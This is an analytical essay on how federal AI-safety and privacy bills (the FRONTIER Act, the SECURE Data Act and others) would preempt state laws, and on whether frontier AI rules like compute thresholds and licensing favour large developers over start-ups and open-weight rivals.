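Limits on lawsuits may also appear far from the preemption clause. Both bills protect licensed auditors from almost all suits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The June draft's clause preserving common-law remedies does not limit this immunity, because it begins "Nothing in this section"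 and the immunity is in a different section. The immunity would displace state law just as the preemption clause does, though some protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to audit frontier models.

States could still enforce their general consumer protection laws under both bills. For example, a state attorney general could sue a developer for deceiving customers by falsely claiming to have tested a model for dangerous abilities. But a state could not use its consumer protection law to issue a new regulation specifying which test results frontier developers must publish, because that regulation would target AI developers and concern a subject that the FRONTIER Act reserves for the federal government.

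### Three state laws under each clause

The table shows how the clauses apply to the incident-reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and to the two kinds of duty in Colorado's 2024 law. The last column is based on the assumption that Trahan's November revisions would let states be stricter than the federal rules on all three subjects.

| State duty | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Floor, as in the November revisions |
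|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: report incidents within 15 days | Displaced | Displaced before a model's release, arguable afterwards | Probably displaced | Stands |
| RAISE Act: report incidents within 72 hours | Displaced | Displaced before a model's release, arguable afterwards | Probably displaced | Stands |
| Colorado: duties on businesses that use AI in decisions | Displaced | Stands | Stands | Stands |
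| Colorado: developers must give those businesses documentation | Displaced | Unclear | Probably stands | Stands |

The entries for incident reporting under the June draft may look strange, since the sponsors clearly expected to replace state reporting laws. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them. But the draft defines development as activity before deployment, and its savings clause protects state laws that apply to activities "occurring upon or after" deployment. If a developer lost control of a model after releasing it, New York could argue that its reporting duty concerned an activity after deployment. The developer could reply that the RAISE Act as a whole regulates the development of frontier models. New York's argument seems at least as strong on the text alone. The FRONTIER Act removes this uncertainty by naming incident reporting.

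Both House bills would leave in place Colorado's duties on businesses that use AI, because those duties concern use. The documentation duty is harder to classify under the June draft, because a company usually writes the documents while building a system but hands them over when selling it. If Colorado required only that a seller share what it knew about the system's risks, the duty would look like a rule about distribution, which the draft leaves to the states. If Colorado required particular tests during training, the draft would probably displace that requirement. The FRONTIER Act is easier to apply because discrimination in hiring or lending is not among its three subjects. Any later version of Colorado's law would need the same analysis, because the result depends on who has the duty and when it applies.

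The moratorium would have displaced all four duties, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably displace two. A news report could accurately describe either as "preempting state AI laws".

### What the sponsors say, and who asked for the wording

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Trahan's office argued that the safety duties in the June draft "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", and that state attorneys general would still help enforce them. The June draft justifies preemption by describing AI development as a matter of national economic significance and international competitiveness.

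These are reasonable arguments for national rules on the most capable models. They are much weaker for the rest of the June clause, because a state rule about how a hospital tests its own X-ray software would hardly affect America's competition with China. The sponsors' defence also doesn't explain why states should lose their powers before the federal duties begin.

Critics of the June draft objected mainly to the ceiling. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group's own proposals for a federal framework include narrow, conditional preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

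The sponsors then narrowed the clause. A press release on the website Capitol Releases attributes the change to seven weeks of stakeholder feedback. Bullock had publicly asked for preemption limited to auditing, transparency and incident reporting on catastrophic risks, and the FRONTIER Act's three subjects are close to that list. He called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws. Another release there announces support from Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. Other critics also wanted narrower preemption, so the similarity doesn't prove that Bullock caused the change, but it does show that people outside the industry could influence the text. Anyone who says that AI companies captured the clause would have to account for that.

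Tracing any of this wording to AI companies is harder. A trade group that called for "one national standard" might be satisfied with the moratorium, the June draft or the FRONTIER Act, so its general support is weak evidence of who chose the words. A company letter from before June 2026 proposing the phrase "specifically regulating" would be much better evidence. Obernolte may also have wanted a broad clause whether or not any company asked him for it, since he had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a preemption bill with him.

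### When there is no text to read

In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge its decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published the text by 14 September.

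A power to block a model would go well beyond anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the public might gain from the bill even if it displaced both. But "override state AI laws" could describe a clause as broad as the moratorium or as narrow as the FRONTIER Act's. A clause as broad as the moratorium would also displace Colorado's rules on hiring and lending, and a duty of care to prevent catastrophes would not help someone who lost a job because of a biased program. If only the federal government could enforce that duty, and the bill also displaced state negligence law, people injured by an advanced model could lose their existing right to sue without gaining a new one.

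## How a privacy bill can legalise existing data practices

Companies routinely sell people's location histories and use their browsing histories to choose which advertisements to show them. Some states restrict these practices. A federal law can make them lawful in all fifty states, without expressly permitting them, by setting a standard that they already meet and forbidding states to set a stricter one.

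Maryland, for example, bans the sale of sensitive personal data. If a federal law replaced that ban with a consent requirement, a company could sell data about Marylanders' health or religion once they had clicked "accept". The same requirement would be an improvement in a state with no privacy law, where companies may not have had to ask at all. A federal floor would bring that improvement without overriding Maryland's ban, so the sale would become legal only if the federal law were also a ceiling.

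House Republicans introduced H.R. 8413, the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (SECURE Data Act), in April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would give people the right to see, correct and delete their personal data and to take a copy elsewhere. It would apply to companies that handle data on more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, and to those that handle data on at least 100,000 people and earn at least a quarter of their revenue from selling it.

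### Opt-outs, consent and the privacy notice

Privacy bills involve the same choice between opt-in and opt-out rules as the CAN-SPAM Act did. Many people never change a default, so that choice often decides what happens to their data.

The SECURE Data Act would let people opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and certain automated decisions. It would require opt-in consent for sensitive data, which includes health diagnoses, race, religion, sexual orientation, immigration status, location accurate to within 1,750 feet and any data collected from a person under 16.

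The definitions make the opt-outs narrower than they sound. A sale means an exchange for money, so a website that traded its visitors' data for free analytics software would not be selling it. California also counts exchanges for other things of value as sales. Targeted advertising covers only advertisements based on what people do on unaffiliated websites and apps. A company that owned a search engine, a video site and a map service could therefore combine data from all three to target advertisements, and its users could not opt out. This favours companies large enough to gather plenty of data themselves.

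The opt-out from automated decisions applies only if no human reviews or oversees the decision, and only to refusals of healthcare, rental housing or a job. Including jobs may have little effect, because the bill's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an "employment context".

Fitzgerald (2026), deputy director of the privacy group EPIC, argued in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* that the consent rule is weak too. Many states specify that accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and more than a dozen prohibit "dark patterns", designs that steer people towards a choice, such as a bright "accept" button beside a hidden "decline". The bill does neither, but it does define consent as "specific, informed, and unambiguous". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could therefore argue that a clause buried in a long contract fails the test, though the FTC would have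 to win that argument in court.

A more basic problem is that the data minimisation rule would limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for purposes that the company itself chooses to disclose. If a flashlight app's privacy notice lists "sharing location with advertising partners" as a purpose, then collecting users' locations is necessary for that purpose. Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces a similar rule, has called it an "exploitable standard". Maryland instead limits collection to the data a company needs to supply the product the customer requested, which for a flashlight app would not include location.

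The bill would also require a company to get consent before using data for a purpose incompatible with the ones it disclosed. A shop that collected addresses for deliveries would have to ask customers before using them for something unrelated. The rule would give companies a reason to list as many purposes as possible in the first notice.

### Pseudonymous data and internal research

Pseudonymous data is personal data stored under a code instead of a name, with the key kept separately. None of the bill's consumer rights would apply to it as long as the company protected the key. Those rights include opting out of data sales and targeted advertising, both of which often rely on codes that identify a phone or browser.

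This exemption is justified for access requests, because a company might have to work out which records belong to a person before it could show them, and that would make the data less private. It is much harder to justify for opt-outs, because a company can obey a browser's opt-out signal without knowing who is using the browser.

Location data may reveal who someone is even when a code replaces their name. If a phone is at one house every night and at one office every weekday, a neighbour could probably name its owner. A court might decide that such a record is not pseudonymous, since anyone can find out who lives at the house. Until a court did so, companies could plausibly refuse requests on the ground that the record is pseudonymous.

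Under another exemption, the Act would not restrict a company's ability to collect, use or keep personal data for internal research to "develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology". An AI developer could argue that training a model on its customers' messages is internal research and therefore requires neither their consent nor a disclosed purpose. It is debatable whether training a commercial model counts as internal research, but the bill does not limit the exemption to proportionate or small-scale research.

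### Cure periods, safe harbours and private suits

The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the Act. Before suing, they would have to notify the company and wait 45 days. If the company fixed the problem in that time and promised in writing not to repeat it, there would be "no violation".

A cure period works badly for data sales, because a company cannot take back what the buyer already knows, though it is reasonable for a small company that has misunderstood a new form. If a broker made $1 million a month from unlawful sales and the FTC took two years to notice, the broker could stop when the letter arrived and keep about $24 million, unless a court held that completed sales cannot be cured. The bill leaves that question open. Fitzgerald gives the example of Texas, which sued the insurer Allstate over secretly collected driving data. The bill's cure period would be mandatory and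 permanent, whereas many states have made theirs optional for the enforcer or let it expire after a year or two.

The bill also has a safe harbour. Companies could submit a code of conduct to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have to approve it if it met the Act's requirements and an independent organisation supervised it. A company that followed the code would be presumed to be obeying the law, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. The Secretary would need "clear and convincing evidence" to begin withdrawing approval from a weak code, and its participants would then have 180 days to propose a fix.

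The Act has no private right of action. If a company ignored someone's deletion request, that person could complain to the FTC or a state attorney general but could not sue under the Act. Fitzgerald points out that government agencies usually pursue widespread problems, not one person's complaint. Businesses reasonably object that class actions can impose enormous damages for technical violations that hurt nobody. Congress could meet that objection by limiting suits to actual losses and court orders, as two earlier federal bills did.

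### Virginia's law and its spread

Much of this model comes from the states. A version was introduced in Washington State in 2019 but did not pass. Virginia enacted a similar bill in March 2021, becoming the second state, after California, with a general privacy law. The news site Protocol reported that Amazon originally wrote the bill, with input from Microsoft (cited in Feathers, 2021, *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws*).

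The bill's chief sponsor, state senator Dave Marsden, later confirmed to the news organisation The Markup that an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft, according to The Next Web (2022). Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) draws on confidential Amazon documents. Slashdot's *The Amazon Lobbyists Who Kill US Consumer Privacy Protections* reproduces a passage reporting that Amazon increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over four years before the bill passed.

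This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the sponsor himself has named the lobbyist's employer as the source of the text. It does not show how much of the text legislators changed before voting, or that the donations won any votes.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021) describes how the federation and other groups asked for significant changes before the bill passed, although Marsden blamed consumer groups for "not showing up", according to CPO Magazine. The groups may have arrived after the bill's structure had largely settled, in which case those who wrote the first draft had the advantage of setting that structure before the groups could respond.

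Amazon told reporters that it preferred one federal law to a patchwork of state rules. According to NDTV, it wanted that law to ban the sale of personal data without consent. If Amazon meant opt-in consent, its public position was stricter than the SECURE Data Act, which would require such consent only for sensitive data.

The Markup reviewed more than 20 states in 2021 and found bills built on the industry-backed framework in 14 of them, as Feathers reports. Issue One's *Laboratories of Capture* (2023) covers seven states and describes lobbyists routinely supplying complete bills that closely resembled Virginia's. This evidence is weaker for any particular state than Marsden's admission is for Virginia. Legislators often copy a neighbouring state's law without a lobbyist's help, so similar wording alone does not show who supplied it.

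### The federal bills of 2022 and 2024

Two earlier federal bills offered the public more in exchange for preemption. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 would have displaced state privacy laws, with some exceptions. It would also have imposed a stricter data minimisation duty on companies than most states did, and let people sue for their actual losses or for a court order. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it.

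In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), privacy lawyer David Saunders says some past efforts to pass a federal privacy law failed because lawmakers from California and other states opposed preemption of their own laws. Nancy Pelosi, then the House Speaker and a Californian, objected that the ADPPA did not guarantee the same protections as California's law. Senator Maria Cantwell, whose committee would have handled the bill in the Senate, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

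In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It kept a limited right to sue but would have displaced more state law, including Illinois's law on biometric data and Washington's on health data, according to Quinlan. House Republican leaders opposed it, and civil rights groups withdrew their support when a later draft dropped its protections against discrimination. The committee cancelled a planned vote in June.

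EPIC supported both bills despite disliking their preemption provisions, because it thought their other rules were largely stronger than existing state laws. Its opposition to the SECURE Data Act is therefore harder to dismiss as a rejection of any national standard.

### What the SECURE Data Act would displace

The SECURE Data Act would stop states from enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". The Supreme Court interpreted similar words very broadly in the airline case *Morales*, and the bill has no savings clause to narrow them. The bill also uses the airline statute's phrase "other provision having the force and effect of law". In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), the Court held that this phrase can cover common-law claims, so some people might lose the right to sue over privacy even under judge-made state law.

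Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the clause would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, data breach notification, civil rights and children's safety online. His list is close to a worst case, because under *Morales*, state laws with only a remote connection to the federal subject can survive, and a robocall law might qualify. Breach notification laws are more clearly at risk. Every state requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches, but the bill has no general duty to notify them. Because it would require reasonable data security, companies could argue that it displaces the state laws without replacing them.

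Preemption might also reach companies that the Act exempts. A broker with data on 90,000 people would have no federal duties, but a state law giving those people a right to delete their data would still relate to the Act's provisions on deletion. A court might decide that Congress meant to leave exempt companies to the states, but the clause doesn't make that exception.

The bill would also remove some federal protections. One sentence would repeal the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which it cites only as section 2710 of title 18 of the US Code. That act restricts disclosing what people watch and lets them sue for fixed damages. Companies that share viewing data with advertisers would no longer face those suits. Another provision would mostly end the Federal Communications Commission's authority over phone companies' use of personal data and give the FTC that job.

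The timing is better than in the AI bills. Consumers would gain their rights one year after enactment. Preemption, the data minimisation rule and federal enforcement would all start a year later. State laws would remain in force until then, but the preemption would have no expiry date.

### A location broker under three laws

A hypothetical company buys precise location histories from a weather app and sells them to insurers. It has records on five million people and makes most of its money from these sales.

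California does not require adults' consent before such a sale. Users can tell the app to stop selling their data or to limit its use of their precise location, and they can use a single browser setting to tell every website they visit not to sell their data. They can also send one request asking all registered data brokers to delete their records. California's regulations add a test of whether a use of data matches what people would reasonably expect, which might prevent a weather app from selling locations to insurers.

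Kentucky's law follows the original Virginia model. The weather app must get consent before it processes a precise location, but a user who wants the broker to delete a record must find that broker and ask. The SECURE Data Act would also require consent. It would add a public FTC registry that makes data brokers easier to find, but people would still have to contact each one separately. The weather app would not have to register, because it sells data about its own users.

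| | California | Kentucky | SECURE Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent needed before the sale | No, but people can opt out | Yes | Yes |
| One request to delete data from all brokers | Yes | No | No |
| Companies must honour a universal opt-out | Yes | No | No, only a study within three years |
| Guaranteed period to cure violations | None | 30 days | 45 days |
| State could later ban the sale | Yes | Yes | No |

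The bill might be stricter than it looks, depending on who must obtain consent. It would forbid any company to process sensitive data "without obtaining the consent of the consumer". If the broker must obtain consent itself, it would have to contact five million people who have never heard of it. If consent given to the weather app is enough, the broker could continue much as before.

The bill's effect therefore differs by state. Kentuckians would see little change at first. Californians would gain a consent requirement but lose the single deletion request. In Maryland, a sale that is now illegal would become legal with consent. Virginia has also moved away from its own model. Fitzgerald lists it among four states that have banned selling at least some kinds of sensitive data, and the bill would override those bans.

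### The June hearing and the bill's prospects

A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on the bill on 3 June 2026. Subcommittee chairman Gus Bilirakis argued that Americans' privacy should not depend on which state they live in. According to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing* (Hendrix, 2026), Kate Goodloe of the software industry group BSA testified that 21 of the 22 state laws share the structure used in the bill. At least 30 amendments have since changed those laws, and she warned that they could lose their common structure.

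Ashli Watts, president of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, said that small businesses could not follow a different strategy in every state. She cited the trillion-dollar estimate of what a patchwork of state laws would cost, which does not measure how much this bill would save. She also said that the state model already protected more than 135 million people and that more than 2,500 state legislators had voted for it.

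Democrats complained that Republicans had excluded them from the drafting. Pallone argued that the bill would keep a failed system in which companies disclose what they do in fine print and people have to protect themselves. Fitzgerald called the bill weaker than the weakest state law. That is an overstatement, since the bill would require consent to process sensitive data, while Utah and Iowa only let people opt out. Her stronger criticism was that the bill lacks common state protections. For example, 19 of the 22 states make companies assess whether risky uses of data do more harm than good.

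Some Republicans also had doubts, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Kat Cammack of Florida wanted a "blatant opt-in" before companies shared people's data. Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he often scrolls through policies and clicks "yes" automatically, and asked what real consent looks like online.

LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with eleven sponsors, all Republicans. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2026 was "vanishingly small". Some privacy provisions may advance separately. In June, House leaders announced a bipartisan agreement on children's internet safety that included privacy and data broker provisions, according to Roll Call's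 *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

### Whether the states' choices answer the charge of capture

Supporters answer the charge of capture by saying that the bill extends a model many states chose. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, said it was modelled on Kentucky's law, which a Republican legislature passed unanimously and a Democratic governor signed. Few lobbying campaigns could by themselves produce that much agreement across so many states, and legislators in both parties found the model acceptable.

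But the 21 states did not make independent judgments, because Amazon helped write an early version and other legislatures worked from similar text. Watts told the subcommittee that her chamber had brought businesses and experts together to negotiate Kentucky's law and was proud of leading the way. Legislators in some states may never have had a realistic chance to pass a stronger law. According to eMarketer's *Big Tech’s funding of weak state data privacy laws*, The Markup found that large technology companies did not support bills without an opt-out system and a bar on private suits, and that legislators rewrote or abandoned those bills. If a legislator can choose only between a weak law and no law, a vote for the weak one shows little about which rules that legislator would prefer.

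California is the only state that doesn't follow the common model. Its voters strengthened its privacy law by ballot initiative in 2020, according to The Markup's *New Privacy Laws Are Coming, but They May Not Be Privacy-Friendly* (2021). One state is too few to show that voters elsewhere would have done the same, but California's vote is some reason to doubt that the model simply reflects what the public wants.

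The supporters' reply is weakest on preemption. Kentucky and Virginia both kept the power to strengthen their laws after passing them, and Virginia has since done so. The states' choices are evidence for the bill's basic rights, and perhaps for leaving out private suits, but none of those states chose to limit how strong later protections could be. The bill also omits protections that many of the same states have adopted.

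Fitzgerald says that the twelve state laws requiring a universal opt-out protect 80 million people. Companies that operate nationwide have already built the technology, so extending it to everyone would cost them mainly advertising revenue. Instead of requiring the opt-out nationwide, the bill would give the Secretary of Commerce three years to study whether it is feasible. The desire for uniform rules cannot explain this choice, because a national requirement would be just as uniform.

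The bill is much weaker than the ADPPA, which the same committee approved almost unanimously four years earlier. Compared with current law, it would benefit people in states without privacy laws and harm people in the strictest states, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the public would be worse off overall. The permanent cure period and the exemption of pseudonymous data from opt-outs are harder to defend on any view of the public interest, since Congress could address the legitimate worries behind them with narrower provisions.

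There is less evidence of company influence on the federal text than in Virginia. Joyce, the bill's sponsor, said that the Republican working group behind it had reviewed more than 250 written submissions and held hundreds of meetings. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* reports that the group consulted consumer advocates as well as industry officials. Joyce also described his task as finding a bill that committee Republicans could agree on. Their existing views might be enough to explain the bill's broad preemption and its lack of a private right to sue.

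## Rules that weigh on open-weight and foreign competitors

Like the SECURE Data Act's definition of targeted advertising, an AI safety law can apply the same rules to every company and still favour the largest. The rivals most at risk are start-ups, foreign companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Fixed costs and licences

Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June that shows roughly what a strict federal law might require. A developer would have to publish a safety framework, certify each year that it had complied, and issue a risk report every six months. It would also have to document each significantly more capable model, hire an independent evaluator, and run a security programme able to stop outside attackers and disloyal staff. Much of this work costs about the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred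 million.

Suppose, using invented figures, that these duties cost every developer $20 million a year plus 0.5% of revenue, and that two developers each earned a 15% profit before the law.

| Millions of dollars a year (invented) | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20,000 | 100 |
| Profit before the law | 3,000 | 15 |
| Fixed cost | 20 | 20 |
| Cost that grows with revenue | 100 | 0.5 |
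| Profit after the law | 2,880 | −5.5 |

The large developer can truthfully say that it pays almost six times as much as the small one. But it loses 4% of its profit, while the small developer starts losing money and will probably close.

The large developer does not necessarily gain from this. If it took over all the small developer's customers, it would earn about $14.5 million more, far less than the $120 million the law costs it. To break even, it would need to win roughly $830 million of sales from failing rivals. But if it was already doing most of this work voluntarily, the law would add little to its costs, and the loss of even one rival could leave it better off. Comparing each proposed duty with what its corporate supporters already do is therefore useful. A match does not prove bad faith, since legislators have good reason to copy practices they know are feasible.

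Penalties can favour large companies too. At the June 2026 draft's maximum penalty of $1 million a day, a 30-day violation could cost the small developer 30% of its annual revenue and the large one 0.15%. Anthropic's framework would scale penalties to global revenue, which would burden small companies less.

A licensing requirement adds delay to these costs, because a company needs permission before it can train or release a model. If the review takes six months, an established developer can keep selling its existing models, while a start-up with enough money to last a year would spend half of it waiting.

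One remedy is to exempt small companies. The June draft would require only developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety plan, Roll Call reported. But under the hypothetical costs above, a company whose revenue reached $500 million would suddenly owe $22.5 million a year, or 30% of its profit. It might prefer to sell itself to a larger rival that already pays the fixed cost. Congress could avoid this by phasing the duties in.

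### The line of 10^26 operations

Revenue says little about how dangerous a model is, so legislators also use compute thresholds, quantities of training computation above which a rule applies. Engineers estimate the computation in a model's main training run with a simple formula:

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would take roughly 10^26 operations, the threshold in the June draft. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, that training run would cost about $140 million. The threshold was meant to exempt small companies, few of which can spend that much on one model.

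The threshold of 10^26 operations may now spare many of the best models as well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might still exceed the threshold.

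The effect therefore depends on whether a duty applies to the company or to the model. If training one model with more than 10^26 operations subjects everything a company releases to the duty, Anthropic would probably remain covered. If the duty applies only to models above that threshold, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt. A rival that trained less efficiently would then have to test and document a weaker model, while Anthropic could release a stronger one without doing so.

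Nothing suggests that Anthropic sought this advantage. Its own framework proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 that legislators chose, and Kaplan volunteered the information that shows 10^26 is a poor threshold. Legislators more likely chose it because the best models needed more computation at the time.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) warned of the opposite danger, that a fixed threshold would eventually cover small companies unable to comply. He put improvements in training efficiency at around 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could take only 2 × 10^25 next year. Computation also becomes cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross any given threshold. The same threshold can thus miss dangerous models and burden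 harmless ones. The FRONTIER Act allows its threshold to be raised but not lowered, which would help the small companies Ball worries about but would not help cover dangerous models that fall below it.

Testing each model for dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but the tests cost money, and a small developer might have to pay for them to prove that it was exempt. Ball would rather regulate companies than models. Anthropic's framework combines two filters that a company can check cheaply. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending threshold matters for open-weight developers because a large company can give its models away and earn little from them directly.

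### Duties an open-weight developer cannot perform

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or switch the model off. Once it publishes the model's weights, it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. Ball notes that monitoring their use is often infeasible, and that users can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computation.

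| Duty | Model kept on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Possible | Possible |
| Publish the results | Possible | Possible |
| Monitor misuse | Possible | Only on the developer's own service |
| Keep safeguards in place | Possible, though imperfect | Impossible to guarantee |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

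A law that required every developer to be able to withdraw its models would ban open weights even if it didn't mention them. Anthropic's framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. An open-weight developer could take down its download page, but that might achieve very little if the model had already been downloaded a million times.

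This burden can be fair. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, which is a good reason for more caution beforehand if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. That reason is much weaker for a model that only translates menus. The duty should therefore depend on what the model can do and how much it adds to what people can already do with other models.

Liability raises a similar problem. Suppose a criminal downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital. If the developer is liable for whatever anyone does with its model, it can limit its exposure only by keeping the weights private. If it is liable only for carelessness, a court can consider whether it tested the model properly and whether the attack was foreseeable. Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies certify developers, who in return receive protection from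 lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Even this could favour closed models, because if certification required monitoring, open-weight developers would fail and only their closed rivals would get the protection.

### From licensing to SB 1047

The dispute over who benefits from such rules goes back at least to May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Critics replied that OpenAI wanted to keep out later competitors, though Altman had also told the senators that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Congress never created the licence, so there was no capture, whatever his motives were.

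Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be disastrous. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluations before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The order matters to small developers because, if evaluations become mandatory before there are enough qualified evaluators, companies that already work with those evaluators are likely to be served first.

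California's SB 1047 is a better test of the capture charge than Altman's testimony, because it was a full bill and companies had to take sides. The 2024 bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, arrange audits and be able to shut down their models, and the state could have sued them over serious harm.

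Open-weight developers objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, and legislators limited the shutdown requirement to models still under the developer's control. Under the bill, anyone who spent more than $10 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have become responsible for the modified model. The original developer kept some responsibility for modifications below those thresholds. These included the modifications that most worried open-weight developers, since removing safeguards is cheap.

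OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which suggests that the bill was not a scheme to protect the leading companies. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law based on model size could give people false confidence because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's disclosure makes Newsom's argument look stronger than it did then, though a bad threshold is a reason to change the threshold and not necessarily to abandon the law.

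### Amodei's plan

By June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough". On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining federal legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and powers to slow frontier AI development. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next, and the government might also be able to block training or releases.

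David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, called the plan regulatory capture. He argued that large labs could absorb its fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, but that it would not work for the many small custom models businesses are building.

Sacks's arithmetic is sound, as the example of the two developers shows, but it matters only if the rules cover small developers. Under the scope in Anthropic's June framework, a company that built a custom model for a chain of dentists would be exempt on two grounds, because it would use too little computation and earn too little money. If Congress left out the revenue and spending tests, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

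The waiting period is harder to judge. It would restrain the leading developers most, since their models are the most useful for building better ones. But a company six months ahead would lose 75 days of its lead if it waited alone, and would keep the whole lead if the law made everyone wait. A mandatory wait would therefore appeal both to someone who sincerely feared runaway AI and to someone who merely wanted to stay in front. Karpf (2026) made a related point in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, agreed that AI needs regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

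Some of Anthropic's conduct supports the sincere explanation. Amodei said the company had pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. Those choices cost money, though 14 days is much less than 60. Amodei also wants the federal law to be mainly a floor and opposes any weakening of existing liability, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company seeking legal protection would usually ask for the opposite.

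#### The leaked draft

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had asked for something closer to the reverse. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill set thresholds of 10^25 operations for compute and $500 million for revenue.

Critics attacked the draft for opposite reasons. Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the chip prices used above, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, so the compute threshold alone would cover many companies. The revenue test would exclude most of them if, as in Anthropic's June framework, a company had to meet both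 tests. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim complained that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

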